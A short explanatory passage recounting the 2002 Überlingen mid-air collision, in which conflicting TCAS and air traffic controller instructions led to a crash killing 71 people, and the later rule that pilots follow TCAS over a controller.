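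On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the collision avoidance system TCAS told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they kept descending. The crew of a Boeing cargo aircraft followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.
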